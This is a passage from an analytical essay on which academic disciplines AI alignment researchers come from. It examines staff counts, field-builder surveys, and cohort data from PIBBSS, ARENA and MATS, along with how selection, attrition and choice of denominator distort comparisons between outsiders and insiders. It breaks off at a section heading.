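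Another commenter doubted that doctorates were so common and looked up the research staff of three non-profit organisations, mostly on their websites and LinkedIn. One in eight at Redwood Research, excluding recent hires, had started a doctorate, as had five of eleven at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and half at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The commenter did not record the subjects of the doctorates, so the count does not show how many researchers came from physics or philosophy.

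It does show how many people a survey would miss if it asked only for the field of their doctorate. If the fractions are headcounts, and ARC's half means one person of two, then only 7 of the 21 researchers had ever started a doctorate. At early Anthropic, half the technical staff had no doctorate. Coding people by the field of their highest degree avoids most of this problem, as long as the coder also looks up bachelor's and master's degrees.

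One reader of the article suggested a follow-up quantitative survey. The interviewer agreed that this would be useful, but had no concrete plans and was slightly wary of tiring people in AI safety with questionnaires. That worry is reasonable in such a small field, but asking what people studied would add perhaps ten seconds to a survey, and AE Studio's respondents completed several personality scales two years later.

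### The surveys for field-builders

By then, field-builders, who try to bring newcomers into alignment, had gathered their own survey data. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* brings together three sets of answers, which mainly concern people who might join the field. This limits their use for describing those already in it.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers between June and August 2022. This is the only one of the three for which the analysis reports anything like a discipline, and the categories are branches of AI. Gates sorted the respondents into them by hand, quickly and without claiming expertise, and the analysis used only the first speciality on each person's list. One category combines trustworthy AI, ethics, fairness and short-term safety, so readers can't pick out the safety researchers. The analysis also sorts people by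 the continent of their first university, but not by what they studied there.

A more basic problem is that the survey sampled only machine-learning researchers, so a physicist who had moved straight into alignment theory would have had little chance of receiving it. Asking about degrees might have shown how many machine-learning researchers began in physics. That would be a helpful comparison, since some physicists in alignment presumably arrived through machine learning, but it would not show what share of alignment researchers began in physics.

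AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, ran a survey in early 2021 that asked respondents what best described their current situation. The analysis compares respondents in academia (27 or 31, depending on the question) with those in industry (38 or 89). This comparison doesn't measure discipline, since universities and companies may both employ philosophers and machine-learning researchers.

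The analysis first described these respondents as people AI Safety Support had already worked with. The survey's organiser corrected this in a comment, saying the team had spread the form as widely as it could. Judging by when the answers arrived, about half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. The sample therefore probably includes many people who were interested in alignment but had never worked on it.

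The last set covers 61 people connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Most said they would next look for a job, internship or fellowship. Many planned to apply for, start or finish a doctorate or another degree, but the analysis doesn't list the subjects.

More unpublished data may exist. In the comments, the organisers of a series of research hackathons offered to share anonymised results from several surveys, including answers to demographic questions they had asked participants. Field-builders had evidently been asking people about themselves for years, and some may have recorded their fields of study.

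The table sets out what each source covers. "Missed" means people whom a census of alignment researchers would need and the source leaves out.

| Source and date | Who was covered | Who was missed | Disciplines reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio, spring 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers, nearly all found through LessWrong | Researchers who don't read LessWrong or who gave up on the form | None |
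| Jones, probably 2021 or 2022 | 24 technical staff at Anthropic, in all kinds of technical work | Everyone at other organisations | Doctorates: 9 physics, 2 philosophy, 1 biology. Others: computer science was the largest group, and the rest were a mix of physics, mathematics, engineering and biology |
| Anthropic, careers page, undated | Technical staff at Anthropic | Everyone at other organisations | About half had no earlier machine-learning experience; no fields given |
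| BestHub, figures to June 2026 | 1,680 engineers at Anthropic | Everyone at other organisations, and probably many Anthropic researchers | 819 computer science, then mathematics, physics and computer engineering; 13 philosophy |
| *How to become an AI safety researcher*, interviews, probably 2022 | 11 people chosen by the interviewer | Nearly the whole field, including everyone who tried and left | Mostly computer science and mathematics; one neuroscience doctorate |
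| Comment on the same article, probably 2022 | Research staff at Redwood Research, MIRI and ARC | Recent hires at Redwood, and everyone elsewhere | None; only whether people had started a doctorate |
| AI Impacts survey, June–August 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | Alignment researchers outside machine learning | Branches of AI only |
| AI Safety Support survey, early 2021 | People interested in AI safety, about half from one video audience | Established researchers with no need of career help | None; academia or industry only |
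| AGI Safety Fundamentals survey, undated | 61 people connected with the course | Researchers who entered by other routes | None |

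## What backgrounds do fellowship and training cohorts have?

Many newcomers enter alignment through a fellowship or a bootcamp. A fellowship is usually about three months of paid research under a mentor, while a bootcamp teaches skills, mostly in machine learning, over a few weeks. Both take people in cohorts, groups that start and finish together.

Cohorts are easier to count than an organisation's staff. The organisers know everyone who took part, including those who soon returned to their old field, and they usually survey participants and publish a retrospective. These programmes are therefore the best-documented source on who is entering alignment. But if a third of this year's entrants were physicists, the share of physicists among all alignment researchers could still be much higher or lower, depending on who joined earlier and who has left. Cohorts also leave out people whom labs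 hired straight from a doctorate and people who started working on the problem at home.

### PIBBSS, a fellowship for outsiders

The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship pairs researchers who study intelligent behaviour in brains, ecosystems or societies with alignment mentors, in the hope that what the researchers know about natural systems will also apply to artificial ones. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship has kept the old name.

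In its retrospective on its first fellowship, held in summer 2022, PIBBSS sorted the 20 fellows by field. About five came from philosophy (formal philosophy or philosophy of science), four from physics, complex systems and related fields, and four from neuroscience or computational cognitive science. Three were biologists, two were economists, one came from chemistry and one from computational social science. No other alignment fellowship seems to have published a full breakdown by discipline.

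PIBBSS marked every figure as approximate. It listed the fellows' "relevant backgrounds" without a coding rule, so a fellow's field could be that of a doctorate or a recent job. Physics is grouped with network theory and biophysics, so the number of physicists could be anything up to about four. All 20 fellows appear to come from outside machine learning and computer science, since neither is among the groups, but one or two of the computational cognitive scientists may have spent their doctorates training neural networks, and a stricter coder might move them to machine learning.

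PIBBSS set out to recruit a cohort made up entirely of outsiders, so the cohort can't be used to estimate the base rate. It does show that people from these fields will come if invited. The proportions within the cohort also partly reflect where the invitation was heard. PIBBSS attracted plenty of applicants from philosophy, physics and the brain sciences, but did poorly with legal theory, political theory and institutional economics.

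The PIBBSS organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. This can't usefully be compared with the MATS result for winter 2023–24, when mentors thought that 77% of the 56 scholars they evaluated could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference. The MATS mentors were judging what scholars might be able to do, while the PIBBSS organisers were judging work already done. A fair test would need the same judges to rate insiders and outsiders on the same scale, and PIBBSS had no insiders.

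PIBBSS was less happy with how little the 2022 fellows had written up by the end of the summer. It suspected that academic incentives were partly to blame, because fellows tended to aim for something like a journal paper when a forum post would have reached other alignment researchers sooner. Judging the fellows by their number of posts that autumn would therefore have underrated them. The organisers also struggled to help fellows apply their ideas to current machine-learning systems, which required more technical background than the introductory teaching had provided.

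Eighteen fellows and 11 mentors took part in 2023. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran that round, report that the typical fellow was a postdoc or near the end of a doctorate, and that fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than in 2022. They don't give a count by discipline, but they mention that the programme had gained more traction in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory than in the social sciences.

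Their list of projects gives some clues to the fellows' disciplines. An assistant professor of law worked on how liability rules could reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Another fellow, who had previously studied the collective behaviour of army ants, looked for unexpected abilities in groups of language models. But a third fellow examined how a standard training algorithm behaves on simple statistical models, which a physicist, a mathematician or a machine-learning graduate could have done. Guessing disciplines from projects has the same weakness as McAleese's sorting of staff by research area.

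Before the first fellowship, the organisers worried that people from such distant fields would be unlikely to stay in alignment. After the second, Nora and Dusan were "positively surprised" by how many remained committed. Fellows had gone on to publish on AI risk, teach university courses on AI safety, join other safety organisations or become PIBBSS research affiliates. This is encouraging, but there is no figure for how many of the 18 stayed, so their retention rate can't be compared with that of a programme with more insiders.

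The 2024 cohort was smaller, with 12 fellows, one of them part-time. PIBBSS names each fellow and project but mentions earlier careers only in passing. One fellow came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. He found that these features tend to occur together in patterns, which challenges the assumption that they are independent. An assistant professor at the University of Toronto worked on the mathematics of learning theory and was considering supervising doctoral students in AI safety. A third fellow was preparing to write about the field as a journalist, and a fourth received a postdoctoral job offer as a direct result of the fellowship.

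PIBBSS noticed that its 2024 projects dealt more with present-day machine-learning systems than those of the year before. Perhaps fellows from other fields had learned more machine learning, or perhaps the programme had admitted more people who already knew it. A count of fellows' backgrounds like the one from 2022 would have settled the question. Without one, it isn't safe to assume that later cohorts came entirely from other fields, especially as the latest call for applicants mentions engineering alongside mathematics and philosophy.

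By mid-2026, PIBBSS (2026) had more than 73 alumni and was planning a cohort of about 20 for Cape Town. The 2022 breakdown therefore covers little more than a quarter of alumni. PIBBSS lists Anthropic, Google, Oxford, Harvard and the UK's AI Security Institute among past fellows' workplaces. In a funding proposal, it also cites safety jobs at OpenAI and the founding of a new organisation, Simplex. These are good outcomes for people who began outside the field, but there is no matching list of fellows who returned to their old departments.

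### ARENA, a machine-learning bootcamp

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London. Participants can spend the first week on the basics of neural networks. They then study interpretability, reinforcement learning and language model testing, and finish with a project. The organisers publish a report after each round, and the table shows the background data from the four most recent reports.

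| Round | Participants | With or pursuing a doctorate | Over a year as software engineers | Other fields and occupations named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 11 | 5 | Data science, pure mathematics, neuroscience, forecasting, computer engineering |
| ARENA 6.0, September–October 2025 | 27 | 7 | 6 | Medical technology, data science, cybersecurity, management consulting |
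| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 7 | 7 | Cybersecurity, data science, university education, building up the effective altruism movement |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 12 | 4 | Epidemiology, neuroscience, particle physics, cybersecurity |

Over the four rounds, 37 of 110 participants (34%) had or were pursuing a doctorate, and 22 (20%) had worked for more than a year as software engineers. Some people may be in both groups. Neither figure gives the share of outsiders. In the first three rounds, the doctorates were in "technical fields", which could mean machine learning or physics. The last column includes few counts, so the particle physics entry for round 8.0 might represent one person or several.

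The mix can also change a great deal in a few months. ARENA described a large part of round 7.0 as mid-career software engineers hoping to leave ordinary software work. In the next round, a large part were doctoral students and postdocs hoping to leave academia, and the doctoral share rose from 24% to 46%, an increase of only five people. Looking at either cohort alone would give a mistaken idea of who attends bootcamps.

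Round 8.0 also shows how much the coding rule matters. Four participants had more than a year's experience as software engineers, but only one was working as one on joining. Eight were listed under AI safety work or fellowships, a category that does not show what they had trained in before. A physicist who had finished another safety fellowship that spring would not appear as a physicist in this list.

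The reports contain some small errors. The occupations listed for round 7.0 add up to 30, although there were 29 participants. For round 8.0, ARENA reports 30 offers in one place and 35 in another. The second figure is probably right, because 27 people started and eight others couldn't attend. In a group this small, each miscounted person changes a category's share by three or four percentage points.

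ARENA's reports contain indirect evidence about how many participants were insiders. People who already know enough deep learning may skip the first week, and 17 of the 111 who started the four rounds (about 15%) did so. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning would have little to learn from that week, so the low figure suggests that such people are a minority. This is weak evidence, since an insider might attend for the company or to refresh old knowledge. Participants' ratings of their own grasp of neural networks before the course also suggest this for the latest round, averaging 5.7 out of 10 in round 8.0, compared with 6.2 in round 7.0 and 6.8 in rounds 5.0 and 6.0. ARENA thought that the many doctoral students from outside AI safety in round 8.0 probably explained that round's lower ratings in other topics.

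Even a precise figure for ARENA would be little help in estimating the figures for other programmes. Machine learning experts don't need a bootcamp to teach them the subject, so they probably make up a smaller share of participants in a course like this than of the field as a whole.

### MATS, the largest programme

MATS now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. One cohort is a fifth the size of the full-time technical staff in McAleese's 2025 estimate (600 people), so MATS probably influences the future mix of backgrounds more than any other programme. It publishes a good deal of data about its applicants and fellows, but breaks it down only by level of degree.

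The longest series is in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), which covers completed applications to five cohorts. The last column of the table below is 100% minus the sum of the published percentages. Small remainders can come from rounding.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Not accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
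| 6.0 | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 2% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 2% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 2% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 0% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 25% |

The doctoral share of applicants rose steadily to 28%, then dropped to 8% in the next round, cohort 10.0. That drop probably isn't real, because it would mean the number of doctoral applicants halved, from about 360 to about 180, while total applications grew by 70%. A quarter of the applicants to cohort 10.0 have no degree level in the table, and the analysis leaves blank answers out of its charts. If all of them were doctoral, the share would be 33%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 33%.

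A changed question is the most likely explanation for the drop between cohorts 9.0 and 10.0. In winter 2023–24, 28% of MATS scholars had a doctorate or were working towards one, but only 10% had finished it, so the wording alone could produce a difference close to that drop. Perhaps the older forms counted current doctoral students as doctoral and the new one did not, leaving many of them in the blank quarter. MATS also rebuilt its admissions for cohort 10.0 and added an explicit question about whether applicants were enrolled as students, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

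In MATS's table, the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share rose in every round until the doubtful last one, when it fell sharply, by 20 points. Over the first four cohorts, the trend is towards more credentials. MATS, however, writes that the bachelor's share has grown and the doctoral share has shrunk modestly, and concludes that applicants are becoming less formally credentialed. The front page of the same analysis, MATS (2026), lists several other data problems, including two panels of the application form that had swapped places, but doesn't mention this one.

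In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of them (46%) responded. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40% and a doctorate for 20%. More than three-quarters were working on alignment, whether in a job, in an internship or independently. The results are not split by field of study, so they can't show whether the physicists stayed in alignment longer than the computer scientists.

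None of these figures shows participants' fields, so they can't be used to separate outsiders from insiders. In a cohort where 28% have doctorates, the 34 people who hold them could all be machine-learning specialists or all be philosophers. MATS was clearly thinking about disciplines before the winter 2023–24 round, when it told prospective applicants that its ideal candidate had done postgraduate-level technical research in a field such as computer science, machine learning, mathematics or physics. Applicants also describe their backgrounds when they apply, so MATS very likely has the information to break down more than 7,000 applications across the five cohorts by field.

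### Six hundred alumni and no degree subjects

In 2025 an analyst reviewed the public profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships. MATS was the largest, with 218 profiles, followed by the governance fellowship GovAI with 118 and the Cambridge-based fellowship ERA with 84. PIBBSS had 31. This is the widest publicly described collection of fellowship records, and it would be the obvious place to look for participants' disciplines.

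The published results don't include participants' academic backgrounds. The analyst studied how people move between programmes and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. The analyst mentions academic background only in a list of questions for future work, which asks how it relates to those moves and gives computer science and policy degrees as the example. The analyst thought this would be fairly easy to answer from the dataset, which suggests that the profiles record what people studied. Researchers can request access to the raw data.

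The dataset's profiles come from LinkedIn, so it includes only alumni who mention their fellowship there. The analyst estimated that these are a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter noted that MATS alone claimed 446 alumni, about twice as many as the dataset contains. The missing alumni may include people who left the field and removed the fellowship from their profiles. If outsiders leave the field more often than insiders, the dataset will understate how many outsiders tried to enter it. The analyst's early estimate that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety has the same problem, and it relied partly on quick subjective judgements. A count of technical researchers would also have to exclude the roughly one third of profiles that come from policy or journalism programmes.

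Fellows' biographies are another source. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* includes a graduate in logic, information and computation who had done research in programming languages and astronomy and had worked in management consulting. A coder could classify him in a few minutes by degree, research or job, but each would give a different discipline. Most programmes publish their fellows' names, and many add a short biography. Two coders could perhaps classify a few hundred people in a week, but would then have to settle disagreements about those with mixed backgrounds.

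### What happens when cohorts are pooled

Few figures are available, and combining cohorts gives a share of outsiders that depends on which programmes are included. For example, if 30% of a MATS cohort of 120 were outsiders, that would be 36 people. The 30% is hypothetical, since MATS publishes no such figure. Adding the 20 PIBBSS fellows of 2022, and counting all of them as outsiders, would raise the share to 40%, or 56 of 140 people.

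The same calculation works for any assumed share. If *p* is the share of outsiders at MATS, the pooled share is (120*p* + 20) / 140. PIBBSS makes up a seventh of the pool and raises the result by a seventh of the distance between *p* and 100%, so the distortion is larger when the share at MATS is lower.

The next table adds the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 and assumes, again for illustration, that half were outsiders.

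| Programmes included | People | If 10% of MATS are outsiders | If 30% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS only | 120 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| MATS and PIBBSS | 140 | 23% | 40% | 57% |
| MATS, PIBBSS and ARENA | 166 | 27% | 42% | 56% |
| PIBBSS and ARENA | 46 | 72% | 72% | 72% |

The bottom row is the most worrying because a survey of published information on disciplines would produce a pool much like it. PIBBSS and ARENA are the programmes that name fields of study in their reports. Such a survey would find that nearly three-quarters of new entrants are outsiders, almost entirely because it left out the largest programme.

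The combined share also depends on the period covered. MATS planned both a summer and an autumn cohort for 2026. With the same assumption that 30% of MATS participants are outsiders, two MATS cohorts and one PIBBSS cohort would give 92 outsiders among 260 people, or 35%. Adding cohorts together also counts some people more than once. The alumni dataset has 665 entries for 647 people across nine fellowships, and it leaves out ARENA, some of whose participants go on to MATS. Counting each person only once would require participants' names.

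Finally, entrants count towards the field's base rate only if they stay. Suppose, again with made-up rates, that 80% of the MATS fellows go on to work in alignment, whatever their background, but only half of the PIBBSS fellows do. The single-cohort pool of 140 then yields 106 researchers, about 39 of them outsiders, so the outsider share falls from 40% to 37%. To measure the real retention rates, each programme would have to record what its fellows trained in and find out, a few years later, where every one of them had gone.

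## How does selection change the mix on the way into the field?

Some people leave alignment after working on it, but many others apply to a programme such as MATS, are rejected and never appear on any list of researchers.

Suppose 100 physicists apply to alignment fellowships. Ten get in, five are still in the field some years later, and those five have had two influential ideas between them. That is 0.02 ideas per applicant, 0.2 per entrant and 0.4 per established researcher. A physics student deciding whether to apply should look at the rate per applicant, because the student may not get in. A fellowship director needs the rate per entrant, which shows how the people the fellowship admits turn out. An employer hiring someone with years of experience in the field needs the rate per established researcher.

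The 0.4 for physicists isn't comparable with a per-entrant figure for machine-learning specialists, because the two figures use different stages. Comparing figures from the same stage can also mislead, because one group may have had to be better than the other to reach it.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

The most detailed public record of such a filter is the same MATS analysis that gave applicants' degree levels. It is dated 10 May 2026 and concentrates on cohort 10.0, the summer 2026 round. It has no named author, and MATS's advice page for applicants doesn't mention it. Its totals fit what MATS publishes elsewhere. The analysis reports 126 offers, or 5.7% of applicants, while MATS tells applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them and announced 120 places for that summer. This agreement makes the totals credible but can't confirm the finer detail. As with the degree levels,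 the text sometimes contradicts the tables, and the tables are safer to rely on.

Mentors at MATS work in streams, each with its own research agenda and places for fellows. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts, after removing seven duplicate applications:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
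| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Heard from at least one stream (for example, with an interview or work test) | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people whom mentors ranked went on a waiting list.

Applicants also chose one or more research tracks. The percentages in the next table are shares of everyone who chose that track.

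| Track | Applied | Ranked | Offers | Share ranked | Share offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 | 107 | 8.7% | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 25 | 20 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 | 10.9% | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 30 | 17 | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 14 | 6 | 5.1% | 2.2% |

(The accompanying text credits the compute track with higher pass rates than the empirical track at most stages. In the table its rates are lower at every stage.)

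The offers in the table add up to 186, although only 126 people received one, because the rows overlap. Someone who chose both theory and empirical work and then got a place with an empirical mentor is counted in both rows. Only 19 offers went to people who had not chosen the empirical track, so at least 17 of the 36 successful theory applicants had also chosen that track.

Splitting the applicants by whether they chose the empirical track removes the overlap. Mentors ranked 8.7% of those who chose it and 8.1% of the 520 who didn't, but 73% of the ranked applicants in the empirical group received an offer, compared with 45% in the other group. The most likely reason is that there were fewer places outside empirical work. As MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* points out, cohort size limits offers but not rankings. If outsiders lean towards theory, their offer rate will therefore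 partly reflect how many theory places MATS had.

Tracks also don't correspond to disciplines. On its page for the autumn 2026 empirical track, MATS defines the track by its methods and says it gives educational background less weight there than elsewhere. The backgrounds it welcomes range from machine learning and mathematics to biology and public health.

### How the score treats distant experience

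Most empirical applicants needed a high enough score to reach mentor review. A language model graded their materials against written criteria, and MATS combined the grades into a score from 0 to 4. Research skill made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%.

MATS multiplied each applicant's research grade by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the streams they had applied to, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant, then added the result to the other parts of the score. An applicant with the top grade of 4 on everything would therefore score 4.0, 3.7 or 3.2. One with 2s throughout would lose 0.4 points for distant experience, which is about the gap between the average returning applicant (1.93) and the average first-timer (1.51).

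MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the empirical applicants into fifths by score. Mentors ranked 29% of the top fifth, 8% of the next, and 3% or fewer of each fifth below that.

The multiplier grades experience and ignores degrees. A physicist who has published on the inner workings of neural networks could get the full 1.0 from an interpretability stream, while a machine-learning engineer who has spent five years on advertising might get 0.85 or less. Still, someone coming straight from a doctorate on galaxy formation would probably count as distant, so the discount very likely falls more often on outsiders than on insiders. How much more often is unknown. (The policy and governance tracks have their own formula, which MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* describes. It replaces technical execution with analytical communication and has two multipliers,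 for policy and technical relevance.)

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calls the multipliers "essentially optimal". It tested how well scores using other multipliers separated the applicants whom mentors ranked from the rest, measured by the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unranked one. That chance is about 0.67 for the existing score, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. No other pair of multipliers raised it by more than 0.01.

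This is weaker support than it sounds. The values tried for distant experience ran only from 0.4 to 0.7, so the test never removed the discount. The sample was 480 people who had already reached mentor review, so it excluded anyone the discount had kept from getting there. A gain of less than 0.01 could also mean that the multipliers hardly matter within the range tested. Most importantly, the test measures whom mentors chose, so it would give the same result if mentors shared a mistaken prejudice against distant experience.

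### Mathematics counted for more than machine learning

The same test sample allowed a comparison between the weights MATS had chosen and the weights that best predict mentors' rankings.

| Part of the score | Weight MATS used | Weight fitted to rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Research skill, after the multiplier | 50% | 57% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
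| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

The grade for machine-learning engineering did not help predict mentors' choices, and its fitted weight was slightly negative before being rounded up to zero. The fitted weight for mathematics was about three times the old one. However, mentors had ranked only 65 of the 480, and the fitted weights predicted their choices only slightly better than the old ones (0.71 against 0.67). According to the analysis, the machine-learning grade may also overlap too much with the other technical grades to show a separate effect.

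The pattern differs by type of mentor. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* fits the weights separately for three large groups of streams. For interpretability, an applicant one standard deviation higher in mathematics had about three times the odds of being ranked, with the other grades held equal. For AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they are untrustworthy, the effect of mathematics was small and positive, although the paper's text describes it as strongly negative. For tests of dangerous capabilities, it was close to zero. Machine-learning engineering had a modest positive effect in all three groups.

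This is mildly encouraging for mathematicians and physicists who want to work on interpretability. But the grade measures how much evidence of mathematical skill an application contains, and many people with machine-learning doctorates can provide that evidence too. A physicist might gain on mathematics but lose as much on relevance. Without a breakdown by discipline, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

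Some applicants could advance without meeting the common standard. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs his own selection process, had trained 23 of the applicants. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 14 of them failed the common score, yet mentors ranked eight of those 14. Mentors ranked none of the 892 other empirical applicants whom MATS rejected at that stage and who had no special route forward. Nanda may have seen ability that the score missed, or he may have wanted something else. Either way, two people in the same cohort may have met quite different standards.

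References are another possible hurdle. MATS found that a reference from an AI safety organisation was the type most strongly associated with selection. Someone from a physics department is less likely to have one, and may need to be stronger in other ways to get in.

### When one group faces a higher bar

A simple example shows what a higher bar does to the people who clear it. Suppose ten insiders and ten outsiders apply to a fellowship. The true scores in each group run from 1 through 10, one applicant per score, so the groups are equally good. The bar is 6, but the fellowship multiplies each outsider's score by 0.6 before comparing it with the bar.

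The five insiders with scores of 6 to 10 get in, and their mean score is 8. The only outsider who gets in is the one with a 10, whose reduced score is exactly 6. The outsider with a 9 drops to 5.4 and misses.

Among the six fellows, the outsider is better than the average insider. If achievement is proportional to true score, the rate ratio per entrant is 10 to 8, or 1.25. If rejected applicants achieve nothing, outsiders average 1 per applicant and insiders average 4, so the ratio per applicant is 0.25. Depending on the denominator, outsiders look either better or much worse than insiders, even though the two groups are equal.

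The fellowship should change its bar to admit more outsiders, because the rejected outsider with a 9 is better than three of the five insiders who got in. Outsiders are not better as a group, though an observer might conclude that they are, and the fellowship has learned nothing about their talents in general.

The example greatly exaggerates the discount at MATS, where the multiplier applies to only half the score and many outsiders may escape it. For someone with equal grades throughout, distant experience multiplies the whole score by 0.80 and adjacent experience by 0.925. The illusion shrinks accordingly:

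| Multiplier on outsiders' whole score | Outsiders admitted | Their mean true score | Insiders admitted | Their mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.925 | 4 | 8.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 8 |

All of this assumes that the discount is unfair. If distant experience makes people 40% less effective in alignment, the outsider with a 10 will perform like an insider with a 6 and look worse than the average insider. A fellowship that lowered its bar to attract more outsiders could also make outsiders as a group look worse than they are. So it is hard to interpret the performance of the people admitted without knowing the bar for each group and whether it was accurate.

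Selection can also happen before anyone applies. A physicist with a secure post gives up more by moving into alignment than a machine-learning student who can return to industry at any time, so perhaps only the most capable or committed physicists try.

Selection also makes it hard to check whether an admissions test works. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a standard coding test that MATS used in three earlier cohorts. Applicants with higher scores were clearly more likely to get in. Among those who got in, the correlations between test scores and mentors' later ratings were close to zero (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

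That may be right, but the toy fellowship suggests another explanation. People who got into MATS with a weak coding score must usually have had some other strength, which may have earned them good ratings. The test could be useful among all applicants and still look useless among fellows. To find out, MATS would have to admit some people without regard to their coding scores.

Other measures are only somewhat better predictors. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything recorded at the application stage explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. MATS has checked the cohort 10.0 score against one outside measure, a five-hour engineering test set by a stream that MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes as a joint Anthropic and OpenAI project. Among the 87 people who completed the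 test, the correlation between their results and their MATS scores was 0.05, though all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. Cohort 10.0 had no mentor ratings yet because the analysis came out before the fellowship began.

### The people who leave

People rejected by one programme may stay in the field by getting into another or applying again. Kidd has written that many of the applicants MATS turns down are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. About a quarter of the applicants to cohort 10.0 had applied before, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, against 6.2% of first-timers. Adding up applications over several years therefore counts repeat applicants more than once. If outsiders give up sooner after a rejection, fewer of them will get in, even if every round is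 fair.

People who enter the field and then leave are easier to overlook. Suppose 20 outsiders and 20 insiders start work in alignment, and each group has four influential ideas over five years. Ten outsiders and four insiders leave after the first year without having had one. Both groups have had 0.2 ideas per entrant. But because more outsiders left, someone who counts only the people still in the field will find ten outsiders with 0.4 ideas each and 16 insiders with 0.25 each, which makes the outsiders look 1.6 times as productive.

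Counting researcher-years helps a little, since it includes the year that each leaver stayed. The outsiders have four ideas in 60 researcher-years and the insiders four in 84, so the outsiders' rate is 1.4 times the insiders'. This is a fair comparison of what a year of work produced, but a newcomer can't use it to estimate the chance of succeeding at all.

Headcounts of current staff, such as Stephen McAleese's, exclude people who have left the field. Surveys of alumni should include them, but they have little reason to answer. MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, about 95% of the 106 respondents analysed were at AI safety organisations. About 80% were listed as being at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap heavily or contain errors. Even so, the gap between 75% and 95% is what one would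 expect if leavers seldom respond. The analysis includes a warning that the survey favours successful alumni.

It isn't always clear who has left. One former fellow told MATS in an earlier survey that they had a postdoc on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. A headcount would probably omit this person, who could still have an influential idea.

An older study of AI Safety Camp did try to follow everyone. The camp puts newcomers into small teams that spend a few weeks on a research project with a mentor. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, assessed the camp at its organisers' request and disclosed that Arb's directors had attended it. They looked up 101 participants from three past camps, including those who had never answered a survey.

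Twenty-one of the 101 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting the camp project and its follow-ups. Holton and Yagudin then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, who might have moved into safety anyway, which left eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. From this they estimated that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

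The estimate leaves out people who became researchers but would have done so without the camp, so it should not be read as a drop-out rate of 90% or more. Of the 101, 48 had some publication in AI or AI safety. The survey result also depends heavily on the people who didn't reply. Four of the 24 respondents, or 17%, called the camp pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If none of the non-respondents would have said so, the share is 4 of 249, or 1.6%.

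The eight are close to the kind of people a study of outsiders would need, since they became researchers without earlier research experience in AI. But Holton and Yagudin don't report how many of the 101 arrived without that experience, so we can't calculate that group's success rate or compare it with everyone else's.

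## Why can a count of influential ideas not show that outsiders do better?

Suppose a historian of alignment lists the field's 20 most influential ideas and finds that 12 came from outsiders. An idea picked at random from the list then has a 60% chance of having come from an outsider. But a physicist thinking of joining the field wants to know the chance that an outsider who joins will have an influential idea. The list would look the same whether that chance was one in three or one in 300.

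People confused the same two chances during the COVID-19 pandemic. Our World in Data's *How do death rates from COVID-19 differ between people who are vaccinated* (2021) gives the example of an imaginary place with 60 inhabitants, of whom 50 are vaccinated and ten are not. Five people in each group die, so the death rate is 10% among the vaccinated and 50% among the unvaccinated. A headline reporting that half of the dead were vaccinated might still lead readers to think the vaccine was useless.

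### The rate ratio

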